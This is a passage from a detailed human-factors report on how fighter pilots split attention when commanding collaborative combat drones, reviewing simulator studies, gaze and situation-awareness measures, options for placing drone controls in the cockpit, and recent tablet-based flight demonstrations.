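The baseline group steered by hand and read everything from the screen. The sound group also steered by hand, but heard the instructions and an alarm for each gauge failure. The autopilot group typed in the coordinates of the next target and the drone flew there by itself. Every pilot flew one mission with one drone and another with two.

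| Result | Drones | Baseline | Sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 1 | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found | 2 | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Gauge failures detected | 1 | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Gauge failures detected | 2 | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Seconds to detect a failure | 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Seconds to detect a failure | 2 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 11.2 |

Adding a second drone barely changed how accurately the pilots steered. The average error in the baseline group was 2,785 metres with one drone and 2,796 with two. The second drone also did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the pilots' answers about the main targets. But the share of bunkers they found fell by 13 to 17 percentage points in every group. The pilots seem to have prioritised the main job over the search for bunkers.

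Sound halved the detection time for the gauges with one drone and cut it by almost two-thirds with two. The sound group found fewer bunkers than the baseline group, although that difference could easily be chance (p = .24). An alarm saves the pilot a quick look at the gauges, but these pilots apparently didn't use the time saved to search more effectively.

The autopilot group found far more bunkers, partly because pilots who steered by hand strayed from the route, so some bunkers never appeared on camera. Among the bunkers that did appear, the baseline group found 76% with one drone and 52% with two, while the autopilot group found 92% and 79%. Freeing pilots from steering therefore seems to have also helped them spot bunkers that were on camera, and the evidence is stronger with two drones (p < .01) than with one (p < .10).

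### How well each account fits

The single-channel account partly explains the pilots' completion times. When tasks on the two monitors overlapped, pilots on average took longer to finish both than the combined time the tasks took separately. They seem to have lost time switching between monitors. But when a gauge failure on one monitor overlapped with a target inspection on the other, pilots in the sound group could finish both in less than the combined time, which a strict single channel does not allow. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

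With a strict single channel, the second task would also have to wait for the first to end, so every second of extra overlap should add a second to the response time. Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern. This rules out pilots always finishing one task before starting the next, but they could still have been switching a single channel rapidly between tasks.

To test the single-pool account, the researchers gave each task a demand score and added up the scores of simultaneous tasks. The totals correlated strongly with how often pilots asked for instructions to be repeated (0.96) and how many bunkers they found (0.93), but much less with the share of gauge failures they detected (0.49) and the detection time (0.18). Each correlation rests on only six points, one for each combination of group and number of drones, and the researchers chose the demand scores themselves, so the high correlations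 are weaker evidence than they appear. The poor fit for the gauges makes sense because a single-pool account ignores whether a warning is seen or heard.

The separate-resources account predicted that sound would help with the gauges. The researchers also ran IMPRINT, Army software for forecasting workload, using a model based on separate resources. It forecast that sound would reduce interference by 10 to 25% and improve the search for bunkers, but the search didn't improve. Such software can estimate how much capacity a design frees, but not which task the pilot will use it for.

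Wickens and colleagues concluded that a good model needs parts of all three accounts: how hard the tasks are, which senses and responses they use, and how people switch between tasks they can't overlap. The evidence supports this conclusion. The experiment doesn't settle whether touch or voice is better for giving orders, because it varied how the student pilots received information, while all three groups controlled their drones by joystick and keypad. The students also had no aircraft of their own to fly, and the autopilot never failed. The researchers gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to whether one person could control two drones.

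Results for sound are more mixed in other studies. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues gave 12 instrument-rated pilots traffic and flight information on a display or by ear. The display modestly impaired performance because pilots had to look down to read it. But in an earlier study by Helleberg and Wickens, spoken instructions from air traffic control made both flying and communication worse. A sound can draw attention away from a visual task at a bad moment. A brief alarm is probably safer than a long message, which the pilot has to remember or ask to hear again.

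Automating a task may also free less effort than expected. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots steer and watch a set of lights and gauges while a computer did some or all of the work of attacking ground targets. They responded faster to the lights and gauges when they fired the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything. The pilots had to keep checking the computer's work, which may explain why removing the firing task did not leave more attention for the gauges, as it should have if attention were a single pool. Hancock had also told them that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed, so they had something extra to count when it did everything.

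### What a switch costs

Moving between tasks takes time even when both displays are in front of the pilot. A switch cost is the extra time or errors that come from changing to a different task. A resumption cost is the delay in picking up a task after an interruption, compared with continuing it uninterrupted. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* found in three experiments that people can incur both costs in the same sequence of work.

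Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, measured resumption costs in 48 psychology students. The students sorted digits in a fixed sequence of six steps, such as odd or even and then high or low, and were sometimes interrupted to sort letters for two or four seconds. Resumption costs were higher when the interruption came before the third step than before the second or fourth. One explanation is that people group the six steps into two sets of three, so an interruption between the sets is less disruptive than one inside a set. If pilots group their work in a similar way, a non-urgent alert would be less disruptive after they finish an order than halfway through it.

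Even a short delay matters when the aircraft is close to something. Suppose a pilot flying in formation 80 feet from another aircraft looks down at a screen for 2 seconds while their own aircraft drifts towards the other at 3 feet per second. The gap shrinks by 3 × 2 = 6 feet, to 74 feet, before the pilot looks up. If the pilot then needs, say, another half a second to resume the flying task, the gap shrinks by 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 feet in total before any correction begins.

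One such glance is harmless. The length of each glance matters more than the total time spent looking away. At a steady drift of 3 feet per second, a pilot who takes four 2-second glances and corrects after each one never lets the aircraft close more than 6 feet at a time, while a single 8-second look lets it close 24 feet. The distance grows faster if the drift is speeding up. An aircraft that starts with no drift and gains 3 feet per second every second closes 6 feet in 2 seconds and 24 feet in 4, so a glance twice as long allows four times the movement.

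Switching attention is harder when displays are farther apart. In studies that Wickens and colleagues review, people tracked a target and responded to events on a second display. They did worse at both tasks once the displays were more than about 6.4 degrees apart, roughly the width of four fingers at arm's length. Beyond about 30 degrees, a person generally has to turn the head as well as the eyes.

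### Staying too long on one task

Pilots can also fail by not switching their attention. In 1972 the crew of an L-1011 airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. Researchers call this fixation, or cognitive tunnelling.

People have a mild tendency to stay with what they are doing, even in calm conditions. In their 2015 review, Wickens and colleagues combined 25 estimates from experiments in which people could choose when to switch tasks. People stayed with the current task about 60% of the time. When they switched, they chose the easier of the available tasks 63% of the time. In related experiments, people chose an easy task with a noticeable signal over tasks they rated as more interesting and more important. A bright icon and a simple menu for a CCA could therefore draw a pilot away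 from a slow drift in formation, which matters more but gives no signal. Most of these studies used simple laboratory tasks, and many did not overload participants, so the percentages may not carry over to a cockpit.

Fixation is a risk when several machines fail at once. In an experiment by Moray and Rotenberg, people monitored four simulated industrial systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, they took much longer to notice it. Kerstholt and colleagues later gave people a way to stabilise a failing system temporarily while they attended to another. Most didn't use it and tried to finish with one problem before turning to the next. A CCA pilot with two failing aircraft might do the same, even if a quick order could make one of them safe in the meantime.

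This behaviour may be partly a choice. In an earlier experiment with the same drone simulator, pilots who were inspecting a target were slow to respond to gauge failures even when an alarm sounded. Pilots in the 2003 experiment responded quickly, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to the $10 and $5 prizes they had added for the best performers. If they are right, training and clear priorities could reduce fixation. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, and pilots in combat already have stronger incentives than these prizes.

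### Predicting where pilots look

The SEEV model estimates how likely a person is to look at each part of a scene. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They write it as:

P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

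P is the likelihood of looking at an area. The other capital letters are properties of the area or of events there, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where a person looks.

- Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. A flashing symbol scores 4, and a change with no increase in brightness scores 1.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head there from wherever the person is looking now.
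- Expectancy (EX) is how often something changes there.
- Value (V) is how much the information matters to the person's tasks.

An area's value depends on how important each task is and how relevant the area is to that task. In one example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision and 0.1 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display, which does not help avoid a collision, has a value of 0.08.

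A badly placed screen raises the effort term, the only one that is subtracted. The software calculates effort by dividing the angle between two areas by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. A panel 15 degrees below the pilot's line of sight has an effort of 0.17, and a tablet on the thigh, 60 degrees down, has 0.67. With a weight of 1 and everything else equal, the tablet's total is 0.5 lower, a difference as large as the front window's value in the example. The pilot will look at the tablet less often and may take longer to notice that a CCA has stopped jamming.

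Once the pilot is looking at the tablet, the outside world is 60 degrees away, and the effort of looking back makes an outside glance less likely in the model. A low screen could therefore lead to fewer but longer glances at the tablet, which is the worse pattern in formation flight. More salient alerts could offset some of this effort. However, the software assigns salience to an event regardless of where it appears, while a real pilot looking over a shoulder may not see even a flashing tablet.

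The model predicts averages well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared it with records of pilots scanning an automated Boeing 747 cockpit in a simulator, and its predictions of how the pilots divided their attention correlated at 0.85 with their actual scanning. This result doesn't show that the model can predict whether an individual pilot will look up in the next two seconds. The pilots were also monitoring familiar airliner instruments, and nobody yet has the same experience with CCA displays.

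### Measuring gaze

An eye tracker records where the eyes point, and researchers summarise the recording in several ways. Dwell is the time spent looking at an area, often given as a share of the total, such as the Apache copilot-gunners' 49% on the drone's video. Transitions are shifts of gaze from one area to another, such as from the map to the outside view. Time away is the length of each period without a look at an important area.

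Pilots with the same dwell share can face different levels of danger, depending on their time away in each glance. Suppose two pilots in formation each spend 20 seconds of a minute looking down, one in ten 2-second glances and the other in two 10-second glances. At a drift of 3 feet per second, the unseen movement per glance is 6 feet for the first pilot and 30 feet for the second.

Researchers also use entropy, a measure of how evenly or unpredictably a person's gaze is spread. If p is the share of gaze on each area, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the areas. A pilot who divides attention equally among four areas scores 2 bits. One who gives 70% to one area and 10% to each of the others scores about 1.4. A low score can mean useful concentration or dangerous fixation. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* (Ayala, Zafar and colleagues, 2023) found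 that entropy fell when 18 inexperienced pilots flew harder landings. The pilots looked longer at the runway, which was reasonable but left less attention for anything unexpected.

Taking on more work may barely change how pilots divide their gaze. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, a second task raised the share of time inexperienced pilots spent looking at the power gauge only from 5.4% to 6.7%.

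The order in which pilots look at their instruments may indicate their skill better than how they divide their gaze among them. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, recorded 36 pilots landing a simulated light aircraft by instruments in poor visibility, and classed 22 of the approaches as successful. On the final part of the approach, the successful and unsuccessful pilots did not differ significantly in how they divided their gaze among the instruments. However, the two groups did differ in scan sequence. Over the whole approach, the successful pilots' most frequent pattern was to check height and then return to the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. The study did not show that the differences in sequence caused success. The successful pilots also had more experience, and 18 of the 22 held an instrument rating, compared with 8 of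 the other 14.

Earlier in the approach, the unsuccessful pilots made 7% of their fixations outside the cockpit, compared with 1% for the successful pilots. Cloud hid the runway, so there was little to see outside. In close formation, making only 1% of fixations outside would be reckless. An evaluator has to know what the pilot needed to see before judging whether a gaze pattern is good.

Even a perfect gaze pattern doesn't show that the pilot understood the situation. A pilot can look straight at a CCA's icon while thinking about a missile warning, and can notice movement without looking directly at it. Researchers can get closer to what a pilot knows by using gaze as a test. Shillig and colleagues timed how quickly five helicopter pilots' eyes found a named drone among up to seven, but this tests only whether the pilot knows where the drone is.

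### Testing situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot perceives that a CCA called Minion 4 is 30 miles to the north, understands that this is too far away to jam a radar, and anticipates that the radar will detect the formation in two minutes. The pilot could perceive the position correctly and still fail to understand or anticipate its consequences.

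Mica Endsley's three-level definition of situation awareness is the most widely used, although critics think the levels are too tidy for something that changes all the time. Military testers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves situation awareness, but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) points out that there is no standard way to measure it in operational tests.

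The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulator at a moment the pilot can't predict, hides the displays and asks questions such as where Minion 4 is, whether it can jam the radar from there, and which CCA will have to turn back first. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was true in the simulation.

The main alternative is to ask pilots to rate their own awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this after the flight and combines three ratings:

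Situation awareness = U − (D − S)

U is how well the pilot understood the situation, D is the demand on the pilot's attention, and S is the pilot's supply of attention. The formula reflects a different idea of awareness. Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, trace it to a theory by Taylor in which the demand on attention is part of situation awareness.

The combined SART score, U − (D − S), can be higher for a pilot who understood less. Suppose pilots rate understanding (U), demand on attention (D) and supply of attention (S) from 1 to 7. A pilot on a hard mission gives U = 5, D = 6 and S = 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. Another pilot on an easy mission gives U = 3, D = 2 and S = 5, for a score of 3 − (2 − 5) = 6. Anyone using SART to compare CCA displays should therefore report the three ratings separately, because a display that only lowers demand will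 raise the total.

Pilots also can't lower their self-ratings for things they failed to notice. A pilot who doesn't know that Minion 2 has stopped jamming may sincerely report excellent awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. It reports that most comparisons found no significant correlation between SART and tests whose questions have right answers. SART scores were related to workload, and self-ratings of awareness were related to confidence. People who did well on a task also tended to rate their awareness higher, whether or not their awareness had been good.

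Freeze tests have more evidence behind them. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies where researchers expected one, for instance between two displays, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. SAGAT's results therefore usually match researchers' expectations, though some of the expected differences may not have existed. A meta-analysis found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the objection that freeze tests measure memory instead of awareness.

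Moens and colleagues also found that gaze is only loosely related to awareness. Of ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation between the awareness scores and at least one gaze measure. Moens and colleagues conclude that eye tracking captures only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

Because a real aircraft can't be frozen, a tester in flight can use the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which puts questions to the pilot one at a time while the task continues and records how long the answers take. The displays stay visible, and pilots can put off a question until they have time. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. It also hurt performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that used it, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects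 found them. Asking the questions through planned radio calls could make them less intrusive, as it can with secondary tasks, but a late answer might then mean only that the pilot was busy.

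## Where the controls sit: tablet, panel, helmet, stick or voice

In a simulator experiment, fighter pilots flew a looser formation when they also had to command drones from a tablet. McMullen and Grass ran the experiment for a 2013 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*. The experiment comes closer to a CCA pilot's job than the 2003 experiment with students, because the participants were qualified fighter pilots flying their own aircraft.

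The 34 participants had between 400 and 3,200 flight hours. Each followed a computer-controlled lead aircraft in "parade" position, about 80 feet from cockpit to cockpit. Pilots wouldn't normally fly so close in combat, but McMullen and Grass wanted a position where a pilot can quickly see any drift. The lead aircraft turned three times as it intercepted two enemy fighters. The simulators had realistic cockpits and outside views but did not move.

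After a five-minute warm-up, each pilot flew three five-minute sessions. The first was formation flying alone. The other two came in random order, and each added a task:

- In the targeting-pod session, the pilot took down a tank's coordinates from the radio, entered them in the aircraft's computer, read them back and searched for the tank with the jet's infrared camera pod. Hornet pilots practise this often. It took about 47 separate actions.
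- In the tablet session, the pilot used drones to clear a missile battery from the route. The tablet sat on the canopy rail to the pilot's left, and the task took at least 36 actions.

To send a reconnaissance drone, the pilot touched its icon and dragged a line to one of four suspected sites. When the icon turned green, the pilot opened the drone's picture, zoomed in and marked the site as safe or a threat. The last site checked always held two missile launchers. The pilot then sent armed drones. The battery always shot down the first two, and the pilot looked at new pictures to see whether the later drones had destroyed both launchers.

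| | Formation only | With targeting pod | With drones on tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lead aircraft | 166 ft | 238 ft | 281 ft |
| Average standard deviation of the distance | 75 ft | 100 ft | 129 ft |

The standard deviation measures how much a pilot's distance varied within a session. Both second tasks made pilots drop back and hold their position less steadily. Of the 33 pilots in the analysis, 29 flew farther from the lead with the pod than when they only flew formation, and 31 did so with the tablet. Changes in distance this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < .001 for each task). The evidence on steadiness is weaker. The thesis's table lists p-values of .022 for the pod and .007 for the tablet, although its text gives much smaller ones.

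The difference between the tablet and the pod is less certain. The p-values were .015 for distance and .046 for steadiness, but they come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them to .03 and .09.

Three pilots produced most of that difference. They averaged 657, 762 and 803 feet from the lead with the tablet, each at least about 300 feet farther than with the pod. Without them, the average difference between the two tasks shrinks from 43 feet to 14. Twelve of the 33 pilots flew closer with the tablet than with the pod. So for most pilots the new tablet task was about as disruptive as the familiar pod task, while a few almost stopped flying formation. McMullen and Grass had already excluded a 34th pilot, who averaged 704 feet during the second tasks, for ignoring the instruction to stay close, and it isn't clear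 why they kept the other three.

The distances are rough. The simulators could not export them, so the researchers replayed each session and copied down a reading every six seconds. In replays from the Super Hornet simulators, which 25 of the 33 pilots used, the aircraft appeared to jump about. McMullen and Grass picked a limit for each session by looking at its graph, then replaced readings above that limit. Choosing limits this way leaves room for unconscious bias, although seven of the nine tests on the raw data were also significant. Among the 25 Super Hornet pilots, the distance was only 24 feet greater with the tablet than with the pod (p = .10). Among the eight pilots in the other simulators, it was 102 feet greater (p = .04).

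Distance also does not show why a pilot dropped back. Some pilots may have lost track of the lead aircraft, and others may have chosen to make room before looking away. Making room would be sensible, because at a drift of 3 feet per second, an 80-foot gap closes in 27 seconds and a 250-foot gap in 83.

### How hard the pilots found it

Pilots rated their workload almost identically with the tablet and the pod. The scale for each session ran from complete boredom, through an ideal workload, to "helmet fire", pilots' slang for being overwhelmed. Almost all rated formation flying alone below ideal. With either second task added, about 45% of ratings fell between low and ideal, and about 55% between ideal and too high. McMullen and Grass concluded that commanding the drones was significantly more challenging, but only the flying results support this. As in the Apache study, pilots' ratings did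 not reflect a change that an outside measure detected.

Seventy-six percent of the pilots destroyed both launchers. Success with the drones did not predict how well a pilot held formation, so the pilots who flew badly had not simply given up formation to destroy the launchers.

More flight hours did little or nothing to reduce the effect of a second task. From the least to the most experienced pilots tested, the average distance fell by about 25 feet in formation alone and 35 feet with either second task. McMullen and Grass concluded that a second task has an equal effect regardless of experience. That conclusion is too strong, because the data were too uneven for them to fit a satisfactory statistical model and they had left out the newest and most senior pilots. Every pilot was also new to the tablet, however many hours he had in the jet.

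### What the experiment can't show about position

The tablet's position was only one of several differences between the tasks that could explain the looser flying. The drones appeared on a tablet to one side, while the targeting pod's picture appeared on the jet's own displays. The pilots had practised with the pod for years but had learned to use the drones that day, from a slide presentation and a practice run. The drone task also required them to judge photographs and then cope with the loss of two drones.

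The number of actions alone doesn't show how much attention a task takes. The tablet task needed at least one action every eight seconds on average, and the pod task about one every six, so the pod task should have been worse if every action took the same attention. But a pilot can press a familiar button in an instant, and may have to look at a photograph for several seconds to find a missile launcher. McMullen and Grass didn't track the pilots' eyes, and the heart rate and breathing data they recorded with chest straps were too patchy to use.

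One possible cause is that pilots who used the tablet with their left hand had to let go of the throttles. The Hornet's throttles are on the pilot's left, and in formation the pilot uses them to control the distance from the lead aircraft. If so, putting the same tablet on the right might have disrupted distance control less and steering more.

To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have the same pilots do the same drone task, with the same number of touches, with the controls on the thigh, on the canopy rail and on the main panel. After enough practice to make the task familiar, different pilots would use the positions in different orders. The lead aircraft would have to fly on the left in some runs and on the right in others, because a tablet on the left rail is closer to the pilot's line of sight when the lead is on the left. An eye tracker would record how long each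 look away from the lead aircraft lasted.

The experiment suggests that moving the controls to a better place would solve only part of the problem. When pilots used the tablet, they dropped 115 feet farther back than when they only had to fly formation. With the pod, they dropped 72 feet farther back, even though they were using built-in displays and a procedure they knew well.

### How the options compare

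The table compares six places for the controls. Its entries are mostly inferred from how the devices work and what pilots say about them, because there are few measurements of pilots using them to command drones.

| Controls | Reach | Glance | Gloves and g-force | Likely errors | Fitting to an existing jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet on the thigh | Short, but one hand leaves the controls | Long way down | Gloves hinder touch; the leg supports the hand | Wrong touch; unseen alert | Quick, apart from the data link |
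| Tablet on the canopy rail | Up and to one side | Short to one side of the aircraft, long to the other | Gloves hinder touch; nothing supports the arm | Wrong touch | Quick, apart from the data link |
| Large panel display | Arm's length | Short way down | Gloves hinder touch; the arm is extended | Wrong touch; wrong menu | Software change, or a new display |
| Helmet display | None, but it needs another device for entries | Almost none | Readable with gloves on; a turning head is heavy | Symbols hide the outside view | New software, and perhaps a new helmet |
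| Stick and throttle switches | None | None to press, some to check | Suits both | Wrong switch or wrong mode | Software change; few spare switches |
| Voice | None | None to speak, some to check | Gloves don't matter; speaking is hard | Misheard order | Speech software and a link to the drone controls |

G-force is the extra load that pilots feel in a hard turn. At 6 g, an arm that normally weighs 4 kilograms feels as if it weighs 24 kilograms. Pilots may most need to redirect a CCA at such a moment, for example when turning hard to avoid a missile.

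### Why the first systems use tablets

Tablets are popular mainly because engineers can put them into existing jets quickly. A fighter's built-in displays depend on its operational flight program, the software that runs the avionics and connects the weapons. Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot who led work on autonomy for the manufacturer Raytheon, told the defence news site TWZ in 2022 that handing a pilot a tablet was faster and easier than upgrading that software, especially during testing. Developers can also change a tablet's menus between flights.

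But the screen is only part of the installation. For a flight in October 2025, engineers equipped an F-22 with a new radio and used a computing module that connects new software to the aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A tablet without a full connection can show a misleading picture. In the Hornet experiment, the tablet's symbol for the pilot's own aircraft never moved, so in a real jet the pilot would have to look at another display and work out the distance to the drones mentally.

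The main objection to tablets is that they give pilots one more place to look. Fino conceded this, although his team was using one. In the SEEV model, a tablet on the thigh is the worst case because it is so far below the line of sight. One advantage of the thigh over the canopy rail is that the pilot can rest a hand on the leg while touching the screen.

Michael Atwood of General Atomics, which makes one of the new CCAs, flew in a jet with a tablet and said that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while thinking about a drone. This is one person's recollection, and his company sells autonomy, but it had also been developing the kind of control he criticised. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's experimental aircraft division, was more neutral. TWZ quotes him as saying in 2024 that touch-based controls might be the fastest way to start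 experimenting but "may not be the end state".

### What pilots want from the controls

Fighter crews seem to prefer buttons they can feel. In *The Next Generation Cockpit*, Weigand and Embacher interviewed 12 aircrew for Europe's planned new fighter: eight pilots and four weapon systems officers, who sit in the back seat. They used 11 of the interviews.

They liked physical keys because they could find them without looking and feel that a press had worked. One said, "I need feedback, that is why I like hard keys personally." They accepted that touch can be quicker for some commands, but doubted that it would work well with gloves or under high g-forces. Some thought control by gesture or eye movement would save time, while others worried that an unconscious movement would give an order.

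They also wanted the most important information in the centre of the cockpit and the controls within easy reach. One complained that single-seat cockpits tend to wrap the controls around the pilot in a U, which can put essential buttons almost behind the pilot. A CCA panel fitted into the last free space in an old cockpit could easily end up there.

Some of their wishes conflict. Almost all feared that a new fighter would give them too much information, yet some wanted most of it visible somewhere. They wanted to keep the critical decisions without managing a drone's every movement. Nearly all objected to a display that changes in response to signals from the pilot's body, and one warned that it could destroy the pilot's situation awareness "in a second".

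These opinions come from a small group and may reflect habit, since the crews had flown the F-4, F-18, Eurofighter, Tornado and Alpha Jet, none of which was designed around a touchscreen. But their doubts about gloves and g-force are specific enough to test, and designers would be unwise to ignore them before someone does.

### A touchscreen experiment without pilots

In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (2022), a touchscreen did about as well as ordinary computer controls, but under much easier conditions than those in a cockpit. Thirty students at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China watched a simulated aircraft's pitch, roll and engine speed, corrected them when they went out of range, picked out enemy aircraft on a radar picture and called back drones that had strayed. They used either the touchscreen or what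 the paper calls a keyboard, though it describes the students clicking with a mouse.

The type of screen had no significant effect on response time (p = .67), error rate (p = .87) or overall workload, although the students found the touchscreen more physically demanding (p = .028). The abstract links touchscreens under time pressure to a significant rise in errors, but the results section attributes the rise to the time pressure, which affected both devices. The test for errors could also have missed a substantial difference, because it compared only 12 error rates, one for each combination of device, difficulty and time limit.

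The students noticed every problem when they had no time limit, but when they had only two to four seconds, more than half of their errors came from not noticing a problem. A better input device can't prevent those errors, because the person never gets as far as giving an order.

The researchers went beyond their evidence when they concluded that touchscreens suit these missions as well as other devices do. The participants were students who had no aircraft to fly by hand, wore no flying gloves and felt no g-force, and the screen stayed in one place. In the earlier research they review, vibration and a target's size and position all affected how accurately people touched it, and one study of airliner cockpits found touch effective only for tasks that need little precision. Larger buttons would be easier to press with gloves on, but fewer of them fit on a tablet.

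### Panels, helmets and switches

With a large panel display, the pilot doesn't need an extra screen. The F-35 already has a wide touchscreen across its panel, so its manufacturer could show the CCAs on the same map as the threats and the other fighters. The pilot then wouldn't have to look down as far or match two maps. Doing the same in an older jet could mean replacing displays as well as software. The pilot can also miss a CCA's failure on a crowded panel, and extra network data did crowd the Apache's display.

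What the panel shows may matter as much as where it is. *Mission management in human autonomy teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich) describes a design concept, developed with fighter pilots, for an interface to manage several drones from a cockpit. The interface organises a mission plan in layers, from its purpose down to its details, so that a pilot can see as much as the situation calls for. A short summary should need a shorter glance than a full plan, wherever the screen is. The pilots' part in developing the concept is not evidence that it lowers workload.

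A helmet display keeps symbols in the pilot's view wherever they look. It could mark a CCA's position in the sky or show that Minion 2 has stopped jamming, so the pilot wouldn't have to look down. This would remove most of the eye movement, but the pilot would still have to switch attention between the symbols and the outside view. A pilot reading a symbol can miss a wingman drifting closer right behind it, and every added symbol covers a little of the outside view. An eye tracker would have trouble telling whether the pilot was reading a symbol or watching the wingman, since the eyes point outside in both cases.

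A pilot using a helmet display also needs a way to enter commands. Switches on the stick and throttle are the obvious choice, because the pilot's hands are already there and can feel the switches through gloves. The pilot might look at a CCA's symbol, press one switch to select that aircraft and press another to send it into a holding pattern. This should work in a hard turn, when reaching for a screen would be slow and tiring.

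The switches already have other functions, as on the F-16's stick. Designers can add modes so that each switch does several jobs, but a pilot who forgets which mode is active may send a command to a CCA instead of to the jet's own radar. Switches are therefore probably better for a few urgent orders, such as "hold", "return" and "cancel", than for drawing a search area. Adding even those few orders means changing the aircraft's software, which causes the delay that tablets were meant to avoid.

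### Voice

Voice control lets pilots keep their hands on the controls and their eyes outside the cockpit. If the separate-resources account is right, it should disturb formation flying less than touch does. Eurofighter Typhoon pilots can already do some routine jobs by voice. Fino told TWZ that voice control of drones was "not a very challenging problem", because pilots speak to human wingmen in set phrases from a tactics manual, so the software wouldn't have to handle random words. He was describing his company's own research and gave no error rates. He also acknowledged that a pilot in a dogfight may get excited and use the wrong words, and that poor communications would cause trouble.

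Small error rates for single words add up over a whole order. If the software recognises each word correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get all five words of "Minion Four, jam northern radar" right only 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Fixed phrases should do better, since the software chooses among a few whole orders instead of thousands of words. The remaining mistakes could be serious. If the software recognises "Four" as "Two", the order is still valid but goes to the wrong aircraft.

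The system can guard against this by reading the order back, but the pilot then has to listen to it, perhaps during a radio call. Showing the order on a display instead makes the pilot look back inside the cockpit. A readback might be worth the time before a CCA fires a weapon, but a nuisance before it changes altitude.

The crews whom Weigand and Embacher interviewed were almost evenly split on voice control. Supporters said they already talk to wingmen and can do it without looking inside the cockpit. Opponents thought voice was too unreliable for commands and incompatible with high g-forces. Pilots in a hard turn tense their muscles and control their breathing to stay conscious, which makes normal speech difficult. Voice may therefore work worst in a fight and best in calm flight, when a pilot could also use a screen. A cockpit with both voice and switches would cover more situations than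 one with either alone, but pilots would have to learn two sets of commands.

### What the recent demonstrations used

Most of the recent American demonstrations used tablets or interfaces built for tablets. In the October 2025 flight, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA, through a mock mission over Nevada. Lockheed Martin, describing its own product, told TWZ that the effort showed the way to "simple and intuitive interfaces" for single-seat aircraft, but TWZ's account includes no workload figures to support this.

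The two aircraft flew together again in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The pilot sent commands through Bashi, an interface from the software company Autonodyne. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists commands for tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and the engagement of airborne threats. Some of these steer the drone along a route and others give it a whole job, so the number of touches per order probably varied considerably. A record of the pilot's touches and glances would be a better guide to workload than the list of commands.

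The October 2026 flight with an FQ-44 was the first in which an F-22 pilot directed a real CCA. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the drone's software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot gave high-level orders to only one drone, so the flight was an easy test of the controls, regardless of where they were located.

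NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* reports a harder test, in which F-35 pilots used touchscreen tablets to control several CCAs at once during simulated missions. The Navy's announcement gives no workload results, although the simulator could have recorded formation distance, missed radio calls and response times more easily than in flight.

An F-35 parked on the ground also commanded an MQ-20 in the spring of 2026. Autonodyne's announcement on Business Wire says its Bashi tablet controlled the drone from the fighter's cockpit throughout a 3.5-hour flight. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, which appears to describe the same event, reports that the F-35 sent manoeuvres and waypoint changes and received the drone's responses. This is good evidence that the tablet and the data link worked for hours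 at a time, but it doesn't show how well a pilot can divide attention between two aircraft, because the person holding the tablet didn't have to fly the F-35.

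## Delegation: how much the pilot hands over in one order

The Hornet pilots needed at least 36 actions on the tablet to clear one missile battery, and moving the tablet would not have reduced that number. Most of those actions would be unnecessary if the pilot could order the drones to find and destroy any launcher at the four suspected sites. The pilot would then mainly judge pictures and check what the drones were doing.

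### From steering to a shared goal

A pilot can hand over very little of the planning or nearly all of it.

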